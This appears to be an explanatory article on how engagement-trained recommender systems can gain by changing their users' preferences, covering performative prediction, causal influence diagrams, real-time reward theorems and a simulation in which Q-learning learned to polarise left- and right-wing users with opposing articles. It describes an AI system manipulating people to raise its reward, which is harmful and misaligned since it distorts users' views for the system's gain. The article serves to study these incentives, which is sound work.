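# Recommender systems that shift the preferences of the users whose feedback trains them

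## What does it mean for a recommender to shift the preferences it learns from?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user, usually based on what that user and others did before. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube and the products on an online shop's front page. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) distinguish them from search engines because a recommender often has to guess what someone wants without a query. Most recommenders learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time.

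What someone reads this month affects what they want to read next month, and the recommender chose much of what they read. An induced preference shift is a change in a user's preferences caused by the recommender's choices. AI safety researchers became interested in these shifts because a system trained to get clicks could get more of them by turning its users into people who click more.

### Once round the loop

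When a reader opens a news app, the app has far more articles than it has time to score, so a fast, rough filter first cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A model then estimates how likely this reader is to click on each one. Most such models base their estimates on how similar people responded to similar posts, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The app sorts the candidates by the estimate, makes some adjustments (for variety, say) and shows the list. It logs which article the reader taps and which ones the reader ignores. Engineers retrain the model on the longer log, and the retrained model produces the next day's list.

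So the reader's choices shape the data, which in turn shape the reader's later choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated this loop for an online shop, periodically retraining the recommenders on purchases. Individual buyers ended up with broader purchase histories, while demand across the shop generally concentrated on a small set of items, an effect that can arise without any designer intending it.

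Narayanan argues that platforms train on engagement because it is easy to measure. A platform may care about revenue or about keeping users happy for years, but it has no good way to trace either one back to a single post, whereas it can see right away whether a user clicked on a post. He estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok generates more than half a million engagement records in four years. Even so, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are recommended, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. A recommender therefore has a lot of room to increase engagement, whether by predicting better what users will click or by changing users so that they click more.

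### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

Engineers can train the recommender in three main ways. The simplest is supervised prediction, in which they fit a model to logged examples (a user, an article, and whether the user clicked) and the app shows whatever the model scores highest. Training rewards only accurate predictions of the logged data.

A bandit algorithm shows an article, records whether the user clicks, and updates its estimate of how likely that article is to be clicked. It balances showing articles that have done well against trying ones it has rarely shown. *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* (2025) describes bandits as a stateless form of reinforcement learning, meaning they do not account for how one recommendation affects the response to the next.

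Full reinforcement learning puts that dependence back in. It trains a system by trial and error to maximise the sum of rewards over a sequence of actions. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) sets out the standard ingredients, which look like this for the news app:

- The *state* is the system's summary of the reader at the moment it acts, usually a string of numbers computed from the articles she has read so far.
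- The *action* is the article the app puts at the top of her feed.
- The *reward* is her feedback, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The *transition* is the rule that takes today's state and action to tomorrow's state.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later clicks count. Training maximises the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

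The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the objective includes. With $\gamma = 0$, the objective includes only the immediate reward, and the system is called myopic.

The best recommendation can depend on the horizon, as in this made-up example. Suppose the app can lead with a football report, which this reader clicks half the time, or with part one of a long investigation, which she clicks 30% of the time. Merely seeing part one makes her curious enough to click part two the next day with probability 0.8. On a one-day horizon, football wins, 0.5 expected clicks to 0.3. Over two days, showing football twice brings 1.0 expected clicks and the investigation brings 1.1. If second-day clicks are discounted by $\gamma = 0.9$, the investigation still wins, 1.02 to 0.95, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ it loses, 0.70 to 0.75.

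There is nothing wrong with running a serial, but the arithmetic would be the same if a new appetite for angry politics carried over from Monday to Tuesday instead.

### Systems that change their own data

Machine learning methods commonly assume that the data come from a fixed source, unaffected by the model's predictions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A crash predictor trained on summer data does badly on snowy roads, but this shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow. The term covers both good and bad shifts. A good collision alarm, for example, causes a desirable one, because drivers brake in response and avoid the collisions it warned of.

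For recommenders, the shift takes two forms. *Covariate shift* is a change in who uses the service, or $P(x)$, where $x$ is the user. An outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, and its recommender's measured performance may then improve even though nobody has changed their mind. *Concept shift* is a change in what a given user clicks, or $P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is what the user clicks. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes the reader more interested in similar stories.

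A feedback loop can bias a platform's mix of users even when there is no initial bias in representation to amplify. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) analyzes a model in which a newcomer replaces each user who leaves, and the mix of two user groups settles at a biased level.

Only concept shift involves a change in users' tastes, but both forms can raise accuracy, so you can't tell from accuracy alone which one happened. The distinction also depends on what $x$ contains. If a system represents each user by past clicks, someone whose interests have changed appears in the data as a different $x$, much as a new user would.

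*Performative prediction* is a more general theory of models that alter what they predict, dating from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, illustrate it with a navigation app that announces the fastest route out of a concert, sends everyone down it, and so makes it slow. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it induces, so that retraining would leave it where it is. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises

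$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

its average loss $\ell$ on the data that it induces itself. In general the two need not coincide. A recommender could be optimal in this sense partly because it produces an audience that is easy to predict, and the formula would count that as success.

The basic theory fits recommenders imperfectly. It assumes that a population reacts only to the current model, with no memory of earlier ones, whereas a reader's tastes build up over months. Reinforcement learning fits this better because its states can carry the effects of past recommendations, though some extensions of the theory also add memory. Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) represents the data distribution at time $t$ as a mixture, $(1-\alpha_t)\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$,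 where $P_t$ is the part that the model does not affect. Attributing a change in public taste to a recommender requires some estimate of how large that outside part is.

### Three claims that get run together

The statement that recommenders shift preferences can mean at least three things:

- A recommender changes its users' preferences as a side effect of what it shows them.
- Its training objective rewards changing them.
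- It has learned to change them because doing so brings reward. (Researchers call this strategy user tampering.)

The easiest claim to believe is that a recommender shifts preferences as a side effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, assume that any recommender, even a myopic one, will have some influence on preferences. The interesting questions about side effects are how large the influence is and whether anyone should mind. Researchers can sometimes work out on paper, from the training set-up, whether the objective rewards such change, as with the football report and the investigation. To show that a system has learned the strategy of shifting preferences, they have to examine what the trained system does and why.

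Krueger and colleagues distinguish between a reward that exists and a strategy that a system learns. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones is present. It may be hidden from a learner trained with a myopic algorithm, because the algorithm gets no signal about how its choices alter the audience. A learner to which the incentive is revealed may still fail to pursue it, for instance because working out which articles repel which users is too hard, or because improving its predictions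 raises performance more.

These terms do not exactly match the three claims. By the definition above, a recommender that changed preferences by accident would count as pursuing the incentive, even if the reward had nothing to do with it. The claim about a learned strategy requires the incentive to be revealed as well as pursued. Krueger and colleagues also note that a recommender may still change preferences incidentally when the incentive is hidden. They often prefer this to a system with a reason to hold people's preferences fixed, since people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

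The claim that a recommender has an incentive to shift preferences is easily confused with the claim that real systems do shift them. In an online forum thread, *What's the actual evidence that AI marketing tools are...*, a poster asked for evidence that such systems change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Someone replied that if YouTube could turn a person into an extremist, that person would probably watch more YouTube, and linked the papers by Krueger and by Carroll, both of which study simulated users. The reply gave a useful reason to think that the incentive is present, but the poster had asked what real systems do.

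### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the worry, which includes all three claims, comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) quotes the passage. Russell starts from the premise that social media algorithms typically aim to maximise clicks. He writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. The more predictable a user is, the more reliably the platform can pick items they will click, and Russell says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In his account, the algorithm therefore learns to modify its environment, here the user's mind, and the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

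The passage links predictability to revenue too loosely. Someone who reliably clicks on nothing is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing, so predictability pays only when there is something the person will predictably click. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell avoids this problem by saying that the way to maximise clicks is to send people a chain of content that makes them more susceptible to whatever comes later. He adds that the algorithm represents a person simply as a click history, and that he thinks polarisation is a by-product the companies did not intend.

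Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubts that current ones have done so, because making people more predictable is hard. Any gain from it might be lost in the noise, or be trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. This objection is about the size of the effect, so only measurement can answer it.

In the same interview, Russell calls the available data suggestive but not conclusive. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) bases the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations", and he appeals to common sense for the link from extreme views to predictability. He also says that outside researchers cannot run the large-scale experiments that would test the claim, because the companies do not give them access.

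### Telling a preference from a belief or a habit

Access would not remove every difficulty, because nobody can observe a preference directly. Carroll and colleagues treat preferences as a hidden part of the user's internal state, which determines how much the user values each item at a given time. To get from clicks to preferences they have to assume a choice model, a rule for how people choose given what they want. In theirs, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to

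$$(\text{share of the list}) \times e^{\beta \times (\text{value to the user})},$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks what they value.

Suppose that 80% of a reader's clicks go to politics. The formula gives this figure if politics fills 80% of the list and she likes all topics equally, but also if politics fills half the list and she strongly prefers it. If the choice model is right, the platform can tell these cases apart because it knows what it showed her. That knowledge doesn't help it distinguish a stronger preference from more consistent choices, because $\beta$ and value enter the formula only as a product.

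Habit causes a similar problem. Narayanan points out that people attend more to posts near the top of a feed, so if a reader engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts, those choices reflect both taste and position. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, go further and reject the foundational assumption that what users do reveals what they want. They begin by observing that many users seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms.

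Changes in belief are even harder to separate from changes in preference. A reader who clicks on more vaccine stories after seeing a false one may have become more interested in the subject, or may just think there is a scandal to follow. The reader of the investigation wants part two because she knows that part one exists. On a strict view, her preferences never changed, since she always liked finding out how a story ends. They did change under the working definition in this literature, where a preference is whatever hidden state drives choice at the moment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is not well suited to capturing long-term preferences, and that real people's preferences probably change through their beliefs about the world. They could check their estimates against true preferences only because they had written those preferences into simulated users.

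## Why could a system trained on engagement gain by changing its users?

A recommender can gain from changing preferences that it never observes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) shows how by drawing the recommendation problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows mark cause and effect among decisions, rewards and other variables.

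### Building the diagram

In such a diagram, squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for all other variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, but an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so the back-and-forth between a reader and an app appears as a series of time steps.

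In the simplest version for a news app, each time step $t$ has three variables:

- $A_t$ is the article that the app recommends.
- $S_t$ is the reader's recorded behaviour, for example how often she clicked on each category of article in the last hour, the last six hours and the last day.
- $R_t$ is the reward. The app computes it by comparing $S_t$ with $S_{t+1}$ to see whether the latest recommendation got a click.

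The app looks at $S_t$ and chooses $A_t$, and the two together set the odds for $S_{t+1}$.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a thought experiment to show that the simple diagram is missing something. Alice and Bob, two university students, have just joined a platform. Both have seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so in the simple diagram they are equally likely to click on the next recommendation. But if it is an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to click than Bob.

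So the diagram needs another variable, $\theta_t$, for the interests that the record leaves out. (Kasirzadeh and Evans use "interests", "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably.) It also needs an arrow from $\theta_t$ to $S_{t+1}$, because interests affect clicks, and one from $A_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, because reading can change interests. The second arrow only allows for that possibility, and Kasirzadeh and Evans do not model how the change happens. Better records would not remove the need for $\theta$. When they extend the diagram to a platform that also rewards reading time, they have to add a second hidden variable, and the original arrows stay.

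In the completed diagram, a recommendation can lead to reward directly through the reader's recorded response,

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_t,$$

or by way of her interests,

$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}.$$

Designers want the system to gain reward directly, by showing the reader an article that she likes and clicks. The system can also gain reward indirectly, when today's article changes her interests and the new interests change what she clicks tomorrow. The two-part investigation got more clicks over two days than the football report in this indirect way, if curiosity about part two counts as an interest.

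The app can benefit from the longer path without estimating $\theta$ if training captures the pattern that certain recommendations tend to come before days with higher engagement.

### When is a variable worth controlling?

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for whether a system benefits from influencing a variable. One of its running examples is a recommender that chooses between political and apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine the clicks.

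To illustrate the test with made-up numbers, suppose a user clicks on apolitical posts 50% of the time. Political posts stir up her opinions, and she clicks on those 60% of the time, so the system does best by showing them. If she saw the same political posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, she would click only 40% of the time. Because this change in her opinions changes the reward, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over them. In this case the influence also changes which posts the system does best to show, since without it apolitical posts would get more clicks (50% versus 40%).

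Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let $U$ be the total reward and $o$ what the system knows when it acts. For a variable $X$, let $U^{X(a)}$ be the reward the system would get if $X$ alone took the value that some action $a$ would have given it, while everything else followed from the action that the policy chose. There is an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, whichever optimal policy the system follows,

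$$\mathbb{E}[U^{X(a)} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o].$$

Everitt and colleagues also proved that a diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive over $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. If there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever numbers go with the arrows. A path means only that some choice of numbers would produce an incentive, and the real numbers may not. For example, if an app turned football fans into cricket fans who clicked just as often, there would be a path through their interests, but the app would gain nothing by changing them.

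Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term more loosely, for any variable that lies on such a path. They say the system has an *instrumental goal* when it can change the variable and doing so would raise its expected reward. Their diagram also contains many decisions, while the theorem covers only one. The usual solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, or to fix the system's later decisions in advance.

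### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions of user tampering, one for the problem a recommender faces and one for the policy it learns.

User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's unrecorded interests $\theta_t$ at some time step. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its influence on users changed the policy it learned. Formally, this means that $\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$ for at least one state $s$, where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi'$ is the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later interests.

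A recommender may not learn to tamper with its users' preferences even when tampering is learnable. During training, it may never try the sequence of recommendations that produces the gain, or it may have too little data to distinguish the gain from noise. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks and isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, could settle on a harmless policy even when a tampering one would receive more reward.

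The definition of exploitation is too broad, because it includes recommenders that don't change people for gain. Suppose a recommender maximises only the next click, and reading ten political articles happens to make people keener on politics. After ten of them, it recommends an eleventh. In the world without influence, readers with the same record would be less keen, and the same training might lead it to recommend football. The policies differ, so the recommender counts as exploiting user tampering, although it only followed a taste that it had changed by accident. A recommender that learned to hold back irritating posts because they put readers off would also count. A difference between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is therefore not enough to show that a recommender changes people for gain. One also has to check whether it gives up clicks now for the sake of the change, since a system that follows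 tastes from click to click has no reason to do that.

### Which part of the problem changes?

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it is a mistake to treat the user as the recommender's reward function, even though her response determines whether a recommendation earns a reward. If she were the reward function, changing her would be reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the rule that scores it.

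In one account of reward-function tampering, the designers intend certain parameters for the reward function, and nothing the system does affects these intended values. The system receives reward according to its own estimate of them. If its actions can affect that estimate, the system can gain by corrupting the estimate so that mediocre outcomes score well.

The news app's explicit scoring rule gives one point for a click, and this stays the same when a reader's interests change. The change in interests alters the probability that the reader clicks a given article, which is part of the environment's transition function. So Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as *transition tampering*. There is also no fixed intended value of $\theta$ to protect, because the recommendations themselves affect the reader's interests.

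The classification matters because several proposed solutions to reward-function tampering do not work for recommenders. They require that the hidden parameters have no direct effect on the next observed state. A recommender cannot meet this requirement, because its state consists of clicks, and clicks depend on interests. Without information about how past recommendations had gone, it could not learn what to recommend. One proposal without this requirement would reward the system according to a model of the user's preferences instead of the user's actual clicks. The designers would then have to update the model when people change of their own accord, without relying on behaviour that the system had shaped.

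### When the user's own valuation changes

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), the reward function that the system can change is the user's, not the scoring rule in the platform's software. This is compatible with Kasirzadeh and Evans's description, because the rule "one point per click" can stay fixed while the user comes to value different things.

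Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a transition function and one reward function. A DR-MDP, written $\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$, adds $\Theta$, the set of the user's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next external and cognitive states, so the system's actions can affect both.

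The same recommendation can now get a different score depending on which version of the user evaluates it. The usual training objective, $\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, does not specify a version. For recommenders, the way platforms collect feedback settles the matter. A user clicks at step $t$ in the cognitive state she is in at step $t$, so the reward for that step is $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Adding up clicks as they come in therefore amounts to maximising

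$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. (Treating clicks as valuations is a simplification.) The current self scores each moment, and if the system changes that self, the new self scores everything afterwards.

The issue remains if $\theta$ is made part of the state and a single reward function takes it as an input, because someone still has to decide how to score an action that the user disliked beforehand and liked afterwards. Scoring it by her view at the time is equivalent to using real-time reward.

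### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with another Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then leaves him alone for a step he goes back to normal. Normal Bob scores an exposure at $-100$. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at $+100$. Suppose that leaving normal Bob alone scores 0. The totals are then:

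| Steps in the horizon | Expose Bob at every step | Leave Bob alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

Normal Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it changes him, and he then scores each later exposure at +100. Without discounting, the total reward is zero over two steps and positive over three or more. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$, exposing him at every step gives a total of $-100 + 100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above one half.

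The exact score for leaving him alone matters little. Carroll and colleagues give a parallel example of an AI personal trainer and a tired woman on a couch, who dislikes being nudged to exercise until it has energised her. Leaving her alone scores 10 per step. Over two steps, nudging scores 0 in total and leaving her alone scores 20, but over three steps, nudging scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 30. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of the conspiracy theories, so we can't use these scores to tell which kinds of influence are bad.

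A defender of real-time reward could accept the result for Bob too, because if the numbers are right, he ends up with more of what he values. Carroll and colleagues answer that the total is meaningful only if the scores of different selves can be added on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Normal Bob also could not protect himself by reporting a stronger dislike. To block influence over $H$ steps, he would have to score the first exposure below $-100(H-1)$, but the converted Bob could then inflate his own scores in reply, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

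They also construct a case where real-time reward favours influence that *both* selves oppose. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. I find nothing in the objective that would prevent this, because it rewards making the user a more generous scorer, even if the user would prefer inaction. For a platform that counts clicks, the equivalent would be turning someone who clicks sparingly into someone who clicks on almost anything.

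### Long horizons

Bob's conversion costs 100 once and brings in 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this pattern of a one-off cost and a lasting gain. It assumes that:

- the problem has finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part in the transitions;
- the user has only two possible reward functions, the original $\theta_0$ and the changed $\theta_1$;
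- the system can change the user only by taking a particular action in a particular state, and it can reach that state;
- the change is permanent.

Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average of real-time reward per step when the system follows policy $\pi$, starting from state $s$ and a user with reward function $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the initial state, $s_1$ the state just after the change, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never change the user. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$,

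$$\bar{r}(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon.$$

Then, once the horizon $H$ is long enough, every policy that maximises $U_{\mathrm{RT}}$ changes the user.

If the changed user yields more reward per step in the long run than the original user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead gets the most reward by changing the user. The proof relies on the change taking a fixed number of steps, so the system gives up a fixed amount of reward along the way, while the gain afterwards keeps growing with the planning horizon.

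The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with long-run averages of 100 and 0.

"Long enough" can also be very long. A change that loses a hundred clicks at first and then gains one extra click a month takes more than eight years to make up the loss. The theorem also describes the best possible policies, which training may not find.

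Carroll and colleagues define incentives more broadly than Everitt and colleagues do. In their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This includes changes that are only side effects of earning reward in some other way. The distinction hardly matters in the theorem, because the extra reward comes from the changed user.

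### What the argument needs

Put together, the diagram, the example and the theorem support the claim that a recommender can gain by changing its users if four conditions hold:

- *The user's feedback enters the training objective.* If editors' ratings were the only source of reward, and the editors did not care about clicks, a change in readers' tastes would earn the system nothing.
- *The system can change the person who gives the feedback.* This is the arrow from $A_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$.
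- *The changed user yields more reward.* The gain also has to repay the cost of the change within the planning horizon.
- *Training can detect the gain.* The data must cover what users do after a change as well as before it, and training must credit the later clicks to the earlier recommendation. Training on immediate clicks alone gives no such credit, although a short horizon does not rule out every kind of influence.

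Engagement training meets the requirement about feedback by definition, and years of recommendations very likely have some effect on what people like. Whether training can detect the gain from changing users depends on the algorithm and the data. The remaining requirement is that changed users yield more reward. This is a premise of the theorem, and no causal influence diagram can establish it.

### Do changed users yield more reward?

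Researchers have described the supposed gain in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues, citing Russell, write that recommenders can do well by making users' preferences more predictable. Carroll and colleagues (2022) refer instead to preferences that are easier to satisfy. These are not always the same, since a user's preferences can be predictable but hard to satisfy.

Suppose a reader clicks on half the politics stories and half the football stories an app shows her. If the app knows her tastes, it can expect at most 0.5 clicks per recommendation, her click rate on her favourite topic. If her click rate becomes 0.7 for politics and 0.1 for football, the app can get more clicks by showing her only politics, even though her average interest in the two topics has fallen. If her rates instead become 0.45 and 0, her favourite topic is even more obvious, but the app gets fewer clicks than it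 did at the start.

Predictability does help when the app has trouble guessing what a user wants. A reader might want politics on half of all days and football on the rest, with nothing in her record to show which kind of day it is. The app would guess right half the time. If she came to want politics every day, it would guess right every time, and her clicks would double. This example is probably the one that best supports Russell's version of the argument, but how often real readers resemble her is an empirical question.

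In the 2024 paper's examples, whether a system gains by influencing its users depends heavily on the numbers. If the converted Bob scores everything at $-100$, the system never gains by influencing him, at any horizon. Clickbait that leaves readers disillusioned lowers later reward, so a system that plans ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

In another of their examples, a longer horizon favours influence only up to a point, because the reward from the changed user declines. Leaving the user alone yields a reward of 1 per step. Influence yields −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. After five steps, influence has a total reward of 4, against 5 for leaving the user alone. After six it leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to a horizon of fifteen steps. At sixteen it falls behind again, with 15 against 16, and never recovers.

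The gains from recommending more of the same can fade. Someone who has read forty articles on one scandal may want another less than she wanted the second. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) describes research on bandit algorithms whose past choices affect their later rewards, and satiation and boredom are among the main motivations for that research.

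The gain can also vary from user to user, or be small for everyone. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the trained recommender polarised left-wing and right-wing users but not the centrist, because it had no way to influence that user that would increase its reward. A crude rule not designed to polarise anyone earned similar rewards overall.

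## Do learning algorithms discover this strategy in simulations?

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned this strategy in a simulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans built to test for user tampering. It showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, because this made them click more on left-wing articles afterwards. Other simulated recommenders have not learned the strategy, or have shifted users' preferences without any planning. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers programmed the simulated users.

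### Thirty recommendations

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it gets a reward of 1 if the user clicks. The user has a separate probability of clicking on each source, and these three numbers play the part of the hidden interests $\theta$. The recommender sees only how many items it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. There are five users, who start with these click probabilities:

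| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the simulation, recommendations change users' preferences in only one way. Whenever the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking left-wing items by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, an average rise of 5.5%, whether or not she clicks the item. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click right-wing items when shown left-wing ones, while the centrist user's probabilities stay fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from one side seemed unrealistic. The increases are permanent, and no user leaves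 in frustration.

They took the idea of a backlash from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They chose the size of the boost themselves. They call the rule a significant simplification and say they wanted an environment with an effect the recommender could exploit, not an accurate model of people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning. For each situation and action, this algorithm estimates the total reward that will follow if the system takes that action and then acts well, and it corrects the estimates as rewards come in. Large platforms would more likely use deep Q-learning, which stores the estimates in a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the plain version because it provably converges on the best policy. The proof doesn't strictly apply here, because it requires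 the recorded state to contain everything relevant to the next click, and the user's interests are hidden. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether tampering is part of the best policy, and provides weaker evidence about whether an industrial system would learn to tamper.

Training drew one of the five users at random for each run of 30. Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested the learned policy 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users it went through three phases:

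1. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it tried out centrist and left-wing items to find out who the user was.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing items.
3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing items, which the user now clicked more often.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training several times and got the same policy with small variations. The policy also generalized to four users that the recommender had not been trained on. Two were more extreme than anyone in training, and the other two leaned left or right but almost never clicked on centrist items.

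The second phase is the best evidence of a learned strategy, because the recommender shows the strong-left user items she clicks 10% of the time when it could show her items she clicks 40% of the time.

The centrist received recommendations roughly in proportion to their initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the recommender had learned that it could not usefully influence this user. The result shows that the algorithm wasn't polarising everyone indiscriminately, but it isn't evidence that real moderates are safe, because the simulation's rule for preference shifts exempted the centrist from the start.

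### What the opposing items are worth

Suppose the recommender already knows that it is dealing with the strong-left user. If it shows her only left-wing items, it can expect $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks. As a simplification, suppose that $k$ right-wing items at the start would raise her left-wing click rate straight to the cap of 0.75, whatever $k$ is. The expected total is then

$$0.1k + 0.75(30 - k),$$

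which exceeds 12 for every $k$ up to 16. The recommender could spend more than half of the run on items that she mostly ignores and still come out ahead.

Under the actual rule the rate climbs gradually. Using the average factor, it is $0.4 \times 1.055^k$ after $k$ right-wing items, so it takes about twelve of them to reach the cap:

| Right-wing items first | Left-wing click rate afterwards | Expected clicks over 30 |
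| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 14.3 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 14.8 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 12.1 |

The best plan is to show about eleven right-wing items, for a gain of 23%. (These figures ignore the randomness of the factor, which would lower them slightly near the cap.)

The gain depends on two numbers that Kasirzadeh and Evans chose, the length of the run (30 recommendations) and the average boost (5.5%). The first right-wing item loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and adds 0.022 expected clicks to each later left-wing recommendation, so it needs 14 later recommendations to make up the loss. Tampering with this user would therefore lose clicks in a run of 14 recommendations or fewer. It would also lose clicks over 30 recommendations if the average boost were below about 2.6%. As far as I know, nobody has measured this boost for real readers.

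### A crude rule that did about as well

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple rule that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then always picks the one with the highest click rate so far. The rule earned similar rewards. They think this makes the result more worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on a policy that polarises people even though other policies earned about as much reward.

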